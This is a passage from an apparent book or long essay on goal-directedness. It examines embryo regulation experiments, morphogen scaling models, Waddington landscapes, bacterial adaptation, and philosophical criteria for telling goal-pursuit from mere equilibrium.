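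Both views combine a goal with a model of the world and, as with the thermostat in the previous section, an observer can infer one from behaviour only by knowing the other. Suppose a doctor can choose between treatment A, which works only for patients with a certain gene, and treatment B, which works equally well for everyone. An observer varies the probability that the patient has the gene and finds that the doctor switches from B to A when it reaches one half. If the doctor cares only about cures, the doctor must believe that A is twice as effective as B for patients with the gene. But if the doctor also dislikes A's side effects, the doctor must believe that A is more than twice as effective for those patients.

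Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that extends this method to a whole causal model. If an agent with a known utility function acts almost optimally under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, an observer can recover an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the observer can ask unlimited questions and get exact answers. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments the observer would need if each showed only one action. The theorem does not establish whether anything inside the agent represents the recovered model.

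## What dynamical models explain in embryos and adapting cells

Driesch held that no physical process could make a whole larva from half an embryo, and Bertalanffy answered with equations too simple to describe an embryo. Biologists have since written equations for particular embryos and cells, whose constants they can measure or estimate from data. One can use these models to check how much a description without purposes explains in the cases that started the debate.

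### What Driesch's embryos did

In 1888 the anatomist Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. Driesch wanted to confirm this in sea urchins by separating the two cells. Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development* describes how Driesch shook about a hundred embryos at a time in sea water for five minutes. Each batch yielded about ten separated cells. He collected about 50, and 30 of them survived the first few divisions.

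In *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism*, Driesch (1908) recalls that a lone cell at first divided as if its partner were still there, producing an open half-ball of cells. On the first evening, when the embryo had about 200 cells, the rim began to bend inwards. By morning the embryo was a small closed ball, called a blastula, swimming in the dish. A day later it had become a gastrula, the stage at which the gut forms, and it then developed into a pluteus, a larva with long arms.

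Shaking injured many cells, so Driesch's figures are a poor guide to how often a healthy half succeeds. Harvey, in *A New Method of Producing Twins, Triplets and Quadruplets in Arbacia Punctulata*, separated the cells of another sea urchin more gently, by putting the embryos in extra-salty water for five to ten minutes. In about a third of the pairs both cells became perfect larvae, in a third only one did, and in a third neither did. Roughly half of the separated cells produced a perfect larva, and in the best batch 19 out of 20 did. Some whole embryos from the same dishes also developed badly, though fewer did, and Harvey blamed the failures on laboratory conditions and weak eggs. But she had picked healthy-looking swimmers, so the success rate for all separated cells was probably lower.

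*Experimental Embryology* (Jenkinson, 1909) reports Driesch's finding that a larva from half an egg is small because it has half the usual number of cells, each of normal size. A blastula is a hollow ball of cells, so half the cells should cover half the surface and give about 0.71 of the normal radius. Driesch measured 0.75. He also thought that each organ had its proper share of the cells, but the embryologist T. H. Morgan found that small larvae tended to use nearly as many cells for the gut as larvae from whole eggs, about fifty. The proportions were good but perhaps not exact.

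As the embryo divides further, its separated cells can do less:

| Separated cell | What it can become |
|---|---|
| One of 2 | A whole larva |
| One of 4 | A whole larva |
| One of 8 | At most a gastrula, and only in a minority of cases |
| One of 16 | A heap of about ten cells, a hollow ball or a gastrula, depending on where the cell came from |
| One of 32 | Occasionally a gastrula |

Driesch attributed these failures to a shortage of material, noting that the four upper cells of an eight-cell embryo can sometimes form a larva together, though none can do so alone. Jenkinson thought it more likely that the cells lacked some specific substance. The eight-cell stage supports Jenkinson, because its upper and lower cells are about the same size, yet the lower ones form a gut more often. The direction of a cut also affects the result. Driesch could divide a blastula of about a thousand cells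 from top to bottom and get two whole larvae, but when he cut it across the middle, the upper half usually remained a hollow ball.

This weakens Driesch's argument against machines, which assumed that an experimenter can cut an embryo almost anywhere and still get a whole one. A piece can become a whole only if it includes enough of the range from top to bottom, so the embryo has a fixed structure in that direction. Driesch himself proposed that every smallest part of the egg has a direction, like a tiny magnet. A bar magnet cut in two gives two complete magnets, and physics alone explains why. The comparison explains why a half-embryo has a top and a bottom, but not why it has the right proportions.

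Driesch also ran the experiment in reverse, fusing two eggs into one. Most pairs that Morgan managed to fuse grew into double monsters with two guts and two skeletons. Driesch got some of these too, but he also got a single large larva with its organs in proportion and about twice the usual number of mesenchyme cells, which form the skeleton. *A deuterostome origin of the Spemann organiser* reports that later researchers occasionally saw fused embryos form two back-to-belly axes. Fusion therefore has at least two outcomes, and Bertalanffy's favourite example of equifinality covers only the single, proportioned larva. Okazaki and Dan note that most such experiments stopped at the pluteus larval stage, so they did not show whether the larvae could become adults.

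In another experiment, Driesch pressed eggs between glass plates until their cells lay in a flat sheet, each beside the wrong neighbours. After he released the eggs, they developed normally. He concluded that what a cell becomes is "a function of its position in the whole". But a cell can respond only to conditions where it is, so some local condition must vary with position along the embryo.

### Why a simple gradient does not scale

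The biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed that cells read their position from a morphogen, a substance that spreads from a source and becomes weaker with distance. Cells that receive more than some threshold become one type, and cells that receive less become another. If the morphogen diffuses at a rate D and breaks down at a rate k, its concentration c changes as

∂c/∂t = D ∂²c/∂x² − kc

where x is the distance from the source. In an embryo much longer than the gradient's range, the steady state is

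c = c₀e^(−x/λ), with λ = √(D/k)

Here c₀ is the concentration at the source and λ is the range, the distance over which the concentration falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value.

Suppose an embryo is 100 micrometres long, λ is 20 micrometres, and cells become nerve tissue wherever c is above 13.5 per cent of c₀. The boundary then lies at 2λ, or 40 micrometres, and nerve tissue takes up 40 per cent of the length. In an embryo half as long, the boundary is still at about 40 micrometres, so nerve tissue takes up 80 per cent. To keep the proportion at 40 per cent, λ would have to fall to 10 micrometres, which would require the morphogen to break down four times as fast.

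Alan Turing's patterns have the same problem. In 1952 he showed that two substances that react with each other and spread at different speeds can form stripes without a special source. The rates of reaction and diffusion set the spacing, so if a tissue has room for four stripes, a tissue half as long forms two rather than four narrower ones.

Timoshina and Zaraisky (2026), in *Embryonic scaling*, report a general result that covers both cases. In a closed system of reactions and diffusion, a pattern cannot scale perfectly if every substance keeps the same concentration at the same relative position. One can see why by writing the relative position as s = x/L, where L is the length of the embryo, and supposing that the concentration is some function f(s) at every size. At a steady state,

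(D/L²) f″(s) + R = 0

where R stands for the reactions, which depend only on the concentrations. Halving L multiplies the diffusion term by four and leaves R unchanged. Both lengths can satisfy the equation only if f″ is zero everywhere, which makes the profile a straight line. If nothing crosses the ends of the embryo, the line must also be flat, and there is no pattern.

So a half-embryo with normal proportions must have done more than return to the whole embryo's steady state on a smaller scale. At least one substance must have a different concentration, or something outside the patterning system must have changed a rate. Bertalanffy's theorems about equifinality did not show this, because they concerned amounts and not shapes.

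### A gradient that adjusts to the embryo

Frog embryos vary in size even when nobody cuts them. Timoshina and Zaraisky note that diameters within one clutch can differ by up to 38 per cent, which makes the largest embryo more than twice the volume of the smallest, yet all grow into normal tadpoles. Early in the twentieth century, Hans Spemann divided newt embryos and showed that the half that will form the back can grow into a small, well-proportioned embryo, while the opposite half forms only a mass of belly tissue. The back half of a frog embryo can also rebuild the missing belly side.

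The back half contains the organizer, a group of cells that releases a protein called Chordin. Chordin blocks a family of signals known as BMPs, which are strongest on the belly side. Danny Ben-Zvi and colleagues proposed in *Scaling of the BMP activation gradient in Xenopus embryos* (2008) that Chordin also carries BMP from the back to the belly side. Free BMP barely spreads, but BMP bound to Chordin travels easily. An enzyme then cuts the Chordin and releases the BMP. Near the organizer, fresh Chordin soon captures the released BMP again. Farther away, the BMP tends to stay free, so it builds up on the belly side.

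With C for Chordin, B for free BMP and M for the two bound together, the core of such a model is

∂C/∂t = D_C ∂²C/∂x² − bCB − pC + supply from the organizer

∂B/∂t = D_B ∂²B/∂x² − bCB + pM

∂M/∂t = D_M ∂²M/∂x² + bCB − pM

Here b is the rate of binding, p the rate of cutting, and each D a rate of diffusion. This version leaves out the production and loss of BMP. If free BMP does not move, D_B is zero, and adding the last two equations shows that M must be the same everywhere at a steady state. Then B = pM/(bC), so free BMP is highest where Chordin is lowest. Driesch's list did not include this kind of arrangement, in which the same rules hold at every point.

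Shuttling creates a gradient, and a second feedback adjusts it to the embryo's size. The organizer makes ADMP, a BMP-like signal, only while BMP signalling there is low. Removing the belly side of the embryo removes most of the BMP, so the organizer makes ADMP, which Chordin carries to the new far end. As signalling recovers, ADMP production stops.

Ben-Zvi and Naama Barkai, a co-author of the frog model, later described the general principle as expansion and repression. In a stripped-down version, some substance, the expander, increases the morphogen's range λ. Cells make it only where the morphogen is below a threshold T, so it accumulates until even the far end of the embryo reaches T. At that point

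c₀e^(−L/λ) = T, so λ = L / ln(c₀/T)

The range, λ, is now proportional to the embryo's length, L. If c₀ is about 148 times T, then λ is L/5, which is 20 micrometres in the 100-micrometre embryo and 10 in the 50-micrometre one. Nerve tissue takes up 40 per cent of each. A cut brings the far end closer to the source, where it receives too much morphogen. Cells then stop making the expander, and the range shrinks as the existing expander slowly breaks down. No component measures the embryo's length or compares it with a plan.

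The evidence that Chordin moves BMP differs between animals. *Chordin-mediated BMP shuttling patterns the secondary body axis in a cnidarian* describes a relative of jellyfish in which cells make the main BMPs on one side of the embryo but the signal peaks on the other, as expected if Chordin shuttles BMP. *Reconstitution of morphogen shuttling circuits* found that Chordin, a helper protein and a Chordin-cutting enzyme were enough to displace a BMP gradient in a layer of cultured cells. In zebrafish, however, *Dynamics of BMP signaling and distribution during zebrafish dorsal-ventral patterning* found that extra Chordin did not make BMP spread faster. BMP diffused at 2.2 or 2.8 square micrometres a second, depending on the fluorescent label. Zebrafish may therefore form a similar gradient in another way.

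Biologists also disagree about which molecule is the expander in frogs. *Scaling of dorsal-ventral patterning in the Xenopus laevis embryo* compares Ben-Zvi's model, in which the expander is ADMP, with a rival model in which it is Sizzled, a protein that protects Chordin from the enzymes that cut it. Both models fit the scheme of expansion and repression, so the scheme's success does not show which molecules carry it out.

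A more direct test is to look for genes whose activity depends on embryo size and then disable them. In half-size frog embryos, the activity of a gene called *mmp3* falls more than tenfold. Its protein also protects Chordin, so the fall shortens Chordin's range. When experimenters disabled *mmp3* in full-size embryos, the regions that form muscle and the nervous system were too small, as if sized for a smaller embryo. In sea urchins, two genes whose proteins cut Chordin, *span* and *bp10*, are about four times as active in half-size embryos. Disabling them prevented the gradient from adjusting, so at least part of the mechanism is known for the embryos Driesch studied.

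But neither BMP nor Chordin seems to control these genes, and nobody knows how their activity comes to depend on the embryo's size. Timoshina and Zaraisky suggest a substance that the whole volume of the embryo produces and only the surface removes. In a sphere of radius r, its steady concentration would be proportional to volume divided by surface area, or r/3. This model is Bertalanffy's vessel with a steady state that happens to depend on size. A frog embryo with half the volume has 79 per cent of the radius, so the concentration would fall by only 21 per cent. For this to cause a tenfold fall in *mmp3* expression, the gene would have to respond to roughly the tenth power of the concentration. Several steps in a row might amplify a small difference that much, but the suggestion leaves this amplification unexplained. Another possibility is that the genes respond to greater tension in the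 more sharply curved wall of a small embryo.

The link with size is clearer in zebrafish embryos. A signal called Nodal starts the formation of inner tissues and makes cells release Lefty, which spreads widely and blocks Nodal. When experimenters remove part of the embryo, Lefty becomes more concentrated in the smaller space and shortens Nodal's range. Because size directly affects Lefty's concentration, the embryo needs no separate way to measure its size.

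These models explain how a proportion can stay the same when an embryo's size changes, but not why nerve tissue should take up 40 per cent of the length rather than 60. That proportion depends on the threshold at which cells respond, and an embryo with a different threshold would maintain a different proportion just as well.

### Waddington's valleys

A gradient also doesn't explain why cells become a few distinct types, with hardly any in between, and keep their type after the signal has gone. In *The Strategy of the Genes* (1957), the biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. Each fork is a choice between fates, and each valley ends in a cell type. Waddington called development canalised when it reaches its usual outcome despite small differences in genes or surroundings, which the landscape represents as a valley with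 steep sides.

He also coined the word homeorhesis, from the Greek for "similar flow", for a return to a path. Homeostasis is a return to a state, such as a body temperature of 37 degrees. A tadpole has no constant state to return to, but it may return to the course of development it was on. To see what this involves, let p be the distance a system has travelled along a valley and q its distance from the valley floor:

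dp/dt = 1 and dq/dt = −q

The effect of a sideways push, which changes q, soon dies away, but a delay, which changes p, persists, so the system follows the same path late. Bertalanffy's rats, for example, reached their normal weight late after a vitamin deficiency. For the system to catch up, p would have to increase faster after a delay, which would require another rule and some record of elapsed time.

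The equation dx/dt = x − x³, with attractors at −1 and 1, describes two valleys with a ridge at 0. A signal of strength s tilts the landscape:

dx/dt = x − x³ + s

When s is above about 0.385, the valley at −1 disappears. A cell at −1 that receives a signal of 0.5 takes about five units of time to reach 0. If the signal stops after three units, the cell rolls back to −1, but if it lasts six, the cell continues to 1 and stays there. The model thus accounts for commitment, the point after which a cell no longer needs the signal that changed it.

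In 2012 the physicists Francis Corson and Eric Siggia fitted a landscape of this kind to vulva development in the worm *C. elegans*. The vulva forms from a row of skin cells, each of which can take one of three fates. A nearby anchor cell sends one signal, and the cells in the row send another to their neighbours. Corson and Siggia described each cell's state with two coordinates on a landscape with three valleys, one for each fate. The two signals tilted the landscape in different directions. They estimated the model's constants from how often each fate occurred in mutants and in worms whose anchor cell had been destroyed at various times.

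The fitted model could then predict the results of combining two mutations or treatments. Geneticists had taken some of these results as evidence that the two signalling pathways suppress each other. In the model the signals simply add up, and the apparent suppression results from the curves of the landscape. In 2017 Corson and Siggia reported that the model also correctly predicted experiments near points where a small change in one signal greatly alters the effect of the other.

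Meritxell Sáez and colleagues applied the method to mouse stem cells in 2022. They exposed the cells to two signals, WNT and FGF, in various combinations and for various durations, and used marker proteins to count how many became each type of nerve or muscle precursor. They then simulated landscapes with many sets of constants and kept the landscapes that reproduced the counts. The resulting landscape predicted the mixture of cell types under combinations of signals that had not been used to fit it. It also revealed two kinds of choice. In one, a cell can leave its valley by either of two exits. In the other, the valley has a single exit, and the signals determine which of two valleys it leads to.

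Such predictions are strong evidence that a few coordinates can capture what thousands of genes do together. They are also evidence that the "landscape" is more than a metaphor. But the researchers knew from the start how many cell types there were and gave the landscape a valley for each, then used the data to determine the depths of the valleys and the effects of the signals. The method doesn't explain why the worm has three valleys here, or which genes maintain the ridges between them. Waddington imagined the genes as pegs under the landscape, pulling it into shape with ropes, and a fitted model describes only the surface. The landscapes also describe single cells that receive given signals, so modeling an embryo still requires a model of the gradient that delivers those signals.

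### Partial and exact compensation

An adult cell often has a simpler task than an embryo, which is to keep one quantity steady when conditions change. Bertalanffy used his model of a substance flowing through an organism to show how a steady state can compensate for a disturbance. The substance enters from a supply X at a rate K₁(X − x) and breaks down at a rate k₃x, so

dx/dt = K₁(X − x) − k₃x

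and the steady state is

x* = K₁X/(K₁ + k₃)

With X = 10, K₁ = 1 and k₃ = 1, x settles at 5. Doubling k₃ to 2 lowers x to 3.33. The intake rises from 5 to 6.67, because a lower concentration inside draws in more of the substance. If the intake had stayed at 5, x would have fallen to 2.5, so the extra intake prevents a third of that drop.

This compensation is incomplete whatever the constants, because the extra intake exists only while x is below its old value of 5. The thermostat in the section on feedback had the same limitation and settled at 19 degrees instead of 20.

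Now add a second source of the substance, u, that changes for as long as x is away from 5:

dx/dt = K₁(X − x) − k₃x + u

du/dt = g(5 − x)

Here g is a positive constant. In the second equation, u stops changing only when x is exactly 5. After k₃ doubles, u rises from 0 to 5, which makes up the whole shortfall, and stays at 5 even after the error is gone. The same happens for any other lasting change in k₃, K₁ or X. This is called integral feedback because u adds up all the past errors, as an integral does.

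The value of g affects how x returns, but not where it settles. With k₃ = 2, x swings above and below 5 before settling if g is above 2.25, and approaches 5 without swinging if g is lower. The return is exact only while u can keep growing. If u cannot go above 3, for example, x stops at 4.33.

The number 5 is a problem for an account that avoids purpose, because it is a target written into the rule. In Bertalanffy's equation, the steady state followed from the rates. If exact compensation always needed such a number, a cell that compensated exactly would have to contain something that stood for its goal.

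### Exact return in bacteria

The bacterium *E. coli* achieves exact compensation without one. As it swims, it compares the current concentration of sugar or another attractant with that of a few seconds ago. To do this at both low and high concentrations, it has to get used to each level. When experimenters suddenly add an attractant and keep the level constant, the bacteria almost stop tumbling, then return to their earlier rate of tumbling within minutes.

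Receptors on the bacterium's surface trigger the tumbles when they are active. An attractant makes them less active. An enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, which make the receptors more active again, and another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. In 1997 Barkai and Stanislas Leibler showed that the return is exact if CheR works at a constant rate and CheB acts only on active receptors. With m for the number of tags and A for the receptors' activity, a simple version is

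dm/dt = r − bA

where r and b are the rates for the two enzymes. The number of tags stops changing only when A = r/b, and the concentration of the attractant does not appear in that formula.

Let r be 1 and b be 0.2, so that the steady activity is 5. An attractant lowers the activity to 2. CheR goes on adding tags at a rate of 1, but CheB now removes them at only 0.4. Tags accumulate and the activity climbs until it is back at 5, whatever the new concentration is. One can rewrite the equation as

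dm/dt = b(r/b − A)

which has the same form as du/dt = g(5 − x). The target has turned out to be a ratio of two rates, like the final length E/k in Bertalanffy's law of growth. Someone might reply that the amounts of the two enzymes store the target. In that sense, though, a tap and a leak store the 50 litres at which the tank settles. No part of the bacterium holds a copy of the desired activity and compares the actual activity with it.

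Uri Alon and colleagues tested the idea in 1999 by varying how much CheR the bacteria made, from about half to about fifty times the normal amount. The usual rate of tumbling and the time needed to adapt both changed greatly. But after a dose of attractant, the bacteria still returned to the rate they had before the dose, within measurement error. The equation predicts this because more CheR raises r, which shifts the steady activity r/b without making it depend on the attractant. A model in which exact return required finely balanced amounts of each protein would have failed the test.

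In 2014 Silke Neumann and colleagues found that the return becomes less precise at high concentrations of attractant, probably because the receptors run out of places for tags. The equation then fails for the same reason as when u reaches its limit of 3. Compensation is also incomplete while the concentration keeps rising. If the tags have to increase at a rate of 0.4 to keep up, the activity settles at 3, because 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. The bacterium therefore tumbles less than usual while it swims towards more attractant, so it tends to keep going that way. A cell that also compensated perfectly for rising concentrations could not find food this way.

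The structure of the feedback explains why the bacteria return to their earlier rate of tumbling, but the rate itself depends on r and b. In the experiments with CheR, bacteria with fifty times the normal amount of the enzyme returned to their earlier rate just as precisely, but they tumbled too often to travel far. The genes for CheR and CheB are next to each other and the cell transcribes them together, so many chance fluctuations change both enzymes in the same proportion. This helps keep r/b steady during a cell's life. The model does not explain why the ratio suits a bacterium looking for food, because that depends on which of its ancestors survived, which the equation does not include.

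## What separates pursuing an end from settling into rest

A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and it rolls back if pushed up the side. The marble has both plasticity and persistence, yet almost nobody thinks it is pursuing anything. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. It arises for every account that defines goals by how a system behaves.

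### The marble's equation

Bertalanffy's vessel follows dQ/dt = E − kQ and settles at E/k. Let z be its distance from that steady state, Q − E/k. Because E/k is constant, z changes exactly as fast as Q:

dz/dt = E − k(z + E/k) = −kz

Now put the marble in a bowl of thick syrup, a small distance x from the lowest point. Gravity pushes it back with a force of about ax, and the syrup resists with a force of c times its speed. The two forces almost balance, so

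dx/dt = −(a/c)x

If a/c is 2 per second, this equation is the same as the vessel's with k = 2. A vessel that starts at 20 units is 15 above its steady state of 5, and after one unit of time it is 2.03 above. A marble that starts 15 millimetres from the bottom is 2.03 millimetres away after one second. Someone who saw only these distances could not tell the vessel from the marble.

The change of variables leaves out the flow. At steady state, the vessel still takes in and breaks down 10 units per unit of time, while nothing passes through the marble at the bottom. A condition that distinguishes the two must therefore depend on something other than how they approach their end states.

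Bedau objects to the alternative view that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. Bedau argues that goals would then not exist without people, that undiscovered organisms presumably have goals too, and that caring about a marble does not give it a goal.

### Independent variables

Nagel's remedy was orthogonality, the requirement that the variables controlling a system can vary independently of one another. Tugby explains why it seems to exclude the marble: the laws of motion fix both the force that displaces the marble and the force that restores it. But Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries several readings, along with some related conditions, and rejects them all:

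| Proposed condition | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band meets it, if the band's length varies with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the end state | A steel pendulum above a magnet meets it |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood do not meet it, since each responds only to the blood |
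| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent | Most goal-directed systems do not meet it, because they balance one force against the other |
| These forces are independent apart from connections the system itself provides | The marble meets it, because smashing the bowl breaks the connection |
| The causal link between these forces is not simple and direct | A pendulum meets it if a distant waterfall powers its magnet and the traffic on a bridge sets its length |

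Nagel settled on the fifth condition, with the Watt governor as his example. On open ground, a marble at any position could be on any slope. The bowl ties the slope to the position, just as the governor's linkage ties the steam valve to the engine's speed. The system provides this connection if the bowl is part of it. If the bowl is instead part of the fixed background, the laws of motion seem to provide the connection, but one could treat the governor's linkage as background too. Whether the variables are independent therefore depends on how one describes the system.

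The distinction also depends on which regularities count as laws, as Nagel accepted. In *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, Babcock (2023) imagines that we discover a law that predicts almost perfectly how microbes seek food. On Nagel's account, such a law could mean that the microbes have no goals, but Babcock thinks it would only make their behaviour less mysterious.

### A continuing supply

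Bertalanffy would have pointed to the inflow as the difference. Cutting it off empties the vessel but leaves the marble where it is. In a passage that Drack and Pouvreau quote, he attributes wound healing and the regulation of embryos to the organism's being an open system. Heylighen similarly requires an attractor to be far from equilibrium.

This condition excludes the marble but admits the leaking tank and a pendulum that balances upside down. If a motor shakes the pivot of a rigid 10-centimetre pendulum up and down by a centimetre each way, 30 times a second, the pendulum can balance above the pivot and return there after a small push. The pendulum falls when the motor stops. The upright position is an attractor that needs a continuing supply of energy, but it is no more a goal than the hanging position is.

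A stricter condition would require the energy for the correction to come from something other than the disturbance. Someone who pushes a marble uphill does work against gravity, and the energy stored by the push brings the marble back. When a current carries a torpedo off course, the torpedo has to use its own fuel to return. Rosenblueth and colleagues made a similar distinction in 1943, when they called an object active only if it supplies the energy of its output. The tank is a mixed case, because extra water drains out under its own weight, while the tap replaces water that someone removes.

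### Where the information goes

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, starts from the reversibility of the basic laws of physics, which means that one could in principle work out the world's past from a complete description of its present. If many starting states of a system lead to the same end state, one cannot tell from the end state alone where the system began. That information still exists, so it must have passed into something outside the system, even in the case of the marble's descent.

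Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass only from right to left, so they all end up on the left, wherever they started. To do this, it must record where each molecule was. The entropy of the gas falls because its molecules have fewer possible positions, but the total entropy of the gas and the demon's memory stays the same. Once the memory is full, the demon must erase it, which takes energy. Samengo concludes that a system can reach its end repeatedly only if it takes in order and gets rid of disorder. This exchange is a metabolism in a broad sense, even if the system isn't alive.

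The heat released by a marble settling in a bowl already meets the argument's requirement. Suppose the marble is equally likely to start at any of 16 places, each a centimetre above the bottom. Its starting place then carries 4 bits of information that its final position does not. Friction warms the bowl and the air, and the exact motions of their molecules depend on the marble's path. At room temperature, erasing 4 bits must release at least about 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat. A 5-gram marble releases about 5 × 10⁻⁴ joules on its way down, more than 10¹⁶ times as much. It can also repeat the process if gusts of wind keep pushing it up the side and the air carries the heat away.

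Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy, however trivial, seems to be enough for an observer to attribute a goal. The observer also decides where the system ends. If the system includes every molecule of the bowl and the air, different starts no longer lead to the same end state, just as the gas no longer loses entropy once the demon is included. In Samengo's view, people attribute purposes only when the source of order is not evident or is too hard to keep track of. This may explain why nobody credits the marble with a goal, since the roles of the bowl and gravity are obvious. But that explanation is about observers, and the information requirement applies to marbles and woodpeckers alike.

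### Patterns without energy

A simulated world need not have reversible laws. In Lenia, the grid world introduced in the section on attractors, many different patterns can die and leave the same empty grid, so information about the starting pattern can disappear altogether. Lenia also has no variable for energy, so it can show how much goal-like behaviour is possible without thermodynamics.

Each cell in Lenia has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, it takes a weighted average of the values around it, and a fixed rule turns this average into growth or decay. Cool and colleagues added regions that the cells could not read. A cell near such a region gives more weight to the neighbours it can still read. If a third of the weight is hidden, the rest counts one and a half times as much.

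Cool and colleagues tested four self-maintaining patterns in ten environments, with hidden regions of various shapes and sizes. Each pattern started at the centre, facing each of 360 directions in turn, and the simulation ran for 2,000 steps. This made 14,400 runs in all. Three of the patterns tended to avoid the hidden regions, though nobody had designed them to:

| Pattern | What it did near a hidden region |
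|---|---|
| O2u | Turned away, more strongly as it came closer, and survived longest on average |
| K4s | Often followed the edge and left in a new direction, or changed shape after a head-on approach and re-emerged going the other way |
| K6s | Often travelled along the edge, and withstood long periods with much of its surroundings hidden |
| S1s | Died |

After a disturbance, the patterns restore their shape but not their heading, which Cool and colleagues call partial equifinality. This change of heading helps a pattern avoid hidden regions, because a disturbance on one side turns it towards the other. In O2u, the parts that cause turning lie ahead of the parts where a disturbance is fatal, so the pattern usually turns in time. S1s lacks this protection because its front is vulnerable almost everywhere.

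These patterns meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness, but Heylighen's definition excludes them because no energy keeps them far from equilibrium. Cool and colleagues suggest measuring goal-directedness by the geometry of a system's attractors and basins instead, on a scale that would also include the ball in a bowl. They leave open whether geometry alone is enough.

The electricity used by the computer running Lenia does not help defend Heylighen, because simulating a marble would also use electricity. Geometry also has difficulty with simple cases. A rubber ball that hits a wall deforms, regains its shape and leaves in a new direction, and it bursts if it hits too hard. Like O2u, it can keep its shape at any heading, and the disturbance sends it away from the obstacle. Unlike the ball, the Lenia patterns begin to turn before the hidden region reaches them and re-form in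 new cells as they travel. Any scale based on geometry would have to place them higher for these differences.

### Self-maintenance and targeted systems

The organisational approach requires closure, meaning that the parts of a system produce and maintain one another. The marble fails this test because it makes neither itself nor the bowl, and the tank and the shaken pendulum fail too. The Lenia patterns also fail, because they have no effect on the rule that sustains them. But torpedoes and thermostats fail as well, so closure is at best a mark of organisms, not of goal-directed systems in general.

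Weaker forms of self-maintenance also occur in non-living systems. García-Valdecasas (2021) objects that non-living autocatalysis, in which a reaction's products speed up the reaction, has the defining features of autopoiesis but no purpose. McShea and Babcock give the example of a hurricane, whose eye and eye wall help air flow and so keep the storm going.

In *Living systems are targeted* (2025), García-Valdecasas used a related distinction to criticize field theory. The marble's descent is a terminal process, one that ends in greater entropy. Targeted processes use the same physical tendencies to stay away from equilibrium. Living systems also generate their own sources of guidance, so they are directed towards themselves as well as guided by external fields. García-Valdecasas argues that field theory ignores this difference and therefore counts too many physical processes as teleological.

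The distinction excludes the marble, but staying away from equilibrium is not enough to make a system targeted. A refrigerator also stays away from equilibrium when it uses electricity to keep its inside colder than the kitchen. It does not count as targeted because it does not promote its own organisation, so the objection is incomplete without an account of what makes an organisation a system's own. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, offer the autogen as a proof of principle, arguing that they describe it in enough detail for someone to build it.

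Field theorists had already drawn a distinction that partly answers the objection. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) distinguish goal-directedness, which comes from fields outside the directed thing, from self-directedness. They hold that a system has more agency the more fields it contains and the more deeply those fields are nested. On this view, an organism is largely self-directed. A marble is not self-directed at all, but it still counts as goal-directed, which is what García-Valdecasas objects to.

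### Goals by degree

Babcock's scale of goal-directedness puts the ball in the bowl between a falling rock and a torpedo. McShea and Babcock argue that such a scale would help researchers study how complex goal-directedness developed from simpler kinds when life began. They add that anyone who restricts goals to living things has to explain why goals appeared at exactly the same time as life.

Nagel feared that if nearly every process counted as goal-directed, the concept would no longer distinguish anything. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree can avoid this problem. Everything has a temperature, but the concept is still useful because thermometers give different readings for different things. Field theory needs a comparable way to measure goal-directedness.

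Babcock proposes to distinguish the two by the amount of persistence and plasticity, but the simple scores described earlier would rank the ball above a bacterium. McShea and Babcock instead count the nested levels inside the directed thing and the systems that run in parallel. The ball has no relevant internal levels, while a dung beetle has several in its navigation system alone, along with separate systems for finding mates, avoiding obstacles and repairing its body.

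This ranks the beetle above the ball, but it also ranks systems higher for irrelevant complexity. Suppose the marble sits in a small round-bottomed dish inside a large bowl. The bowl guides the dish and the dish guides the marble. McShea and Babcock's diagram of a bacterium in a food gradient has the same structure, with an outer field and one level of guidance inside the cell. They could reply that a real bacterium has many more levels and parallel systems. But adding more dishes and marbles would not bring the arrangement any closer to having a goal.

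Bedau thinks the marble isn't goal-directed because its return to the bottom of the bowl has no value. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves as before, but its return to the bottom now benefits the animal, so it is part of a goal-directed system. Bedau counts something as a benefit if it promotes a thing's own interests, regardless of what anyone else wants from that thing. Water benefits a plant in this sense, but not the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex needs water to continue.

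The example shows that the marble's motion alone does not determine whether it serves a goal, but something other than value could make the difference. If the organ is to help the animal balance, the animal must register where the marble is and use its muscles to respond. Bedau rejects such suggestions, arguing that a complex solar system can contain a simple equilibrium system without having a goal. But nothing in a solar system registers a deviation and uses a separate supply of energy to correct it. A homing torpedo assembled by accident does both, even if it benefits nobody.

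### A part that registers the deviation

Tugby describes a similar repair to Nagel's account, which is to require negative feedback with something like a sensor. The marble and Bertalanffy's vessel already have negative feedback in the broadest sense. The stricter requirement is that the system have a part that responds to the deviation and controls a separate supply of energy. A thermostat and the Watt governor both have such a part. A bacterium's receptors control the motors that make it swim and tumble. In a frog embryo, the organizer responds to low BMP signalling by making ADMP, using the cells' own energy supply.

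The marble, the tank and the shaken pendulum have no such part. Neither do the Lenia patterns, because every cell follows the same rule and there is no separate energy supply. Of the conditions considered here, requiring such a part best separates the standard examples of goal-directed systems from things that merely settle. It partly preserves Nagel's independence, because one can disconnect the sensor from the supply, and Heylighen's condition, because the correction needs a source of energy. Closure still applies as a narrower condition for organisms, and goal-directedness could still be graded by degree if someone finds a suitable measure.

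Okasha doubts that any account of this kind can succeed, because it would have to exclude the marble, pick out a single goal and allow for goals that a system never reaches. Requiring a sensor and an energy supply helps only with excluding the marble.

Nagel's definition also covers a natural nuclear reactor. About two billion years ago, uranium ore at Oklo in Gabon sustained a chain reaction. Groundwater kept the reaction going by slowing the neutrons, but the heat boiled the water away, and the reaction stopped until more water seeped in. The water responded to the heat and controlled the release of energy from the uranium, much as a thermostat controls a heater. Anyone who says that the thermostat has a goal must say the same of the reactor, or else appeal to the thermostat's designer, whom Nagel left out of the definition.

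## Which goal a system has when it fails

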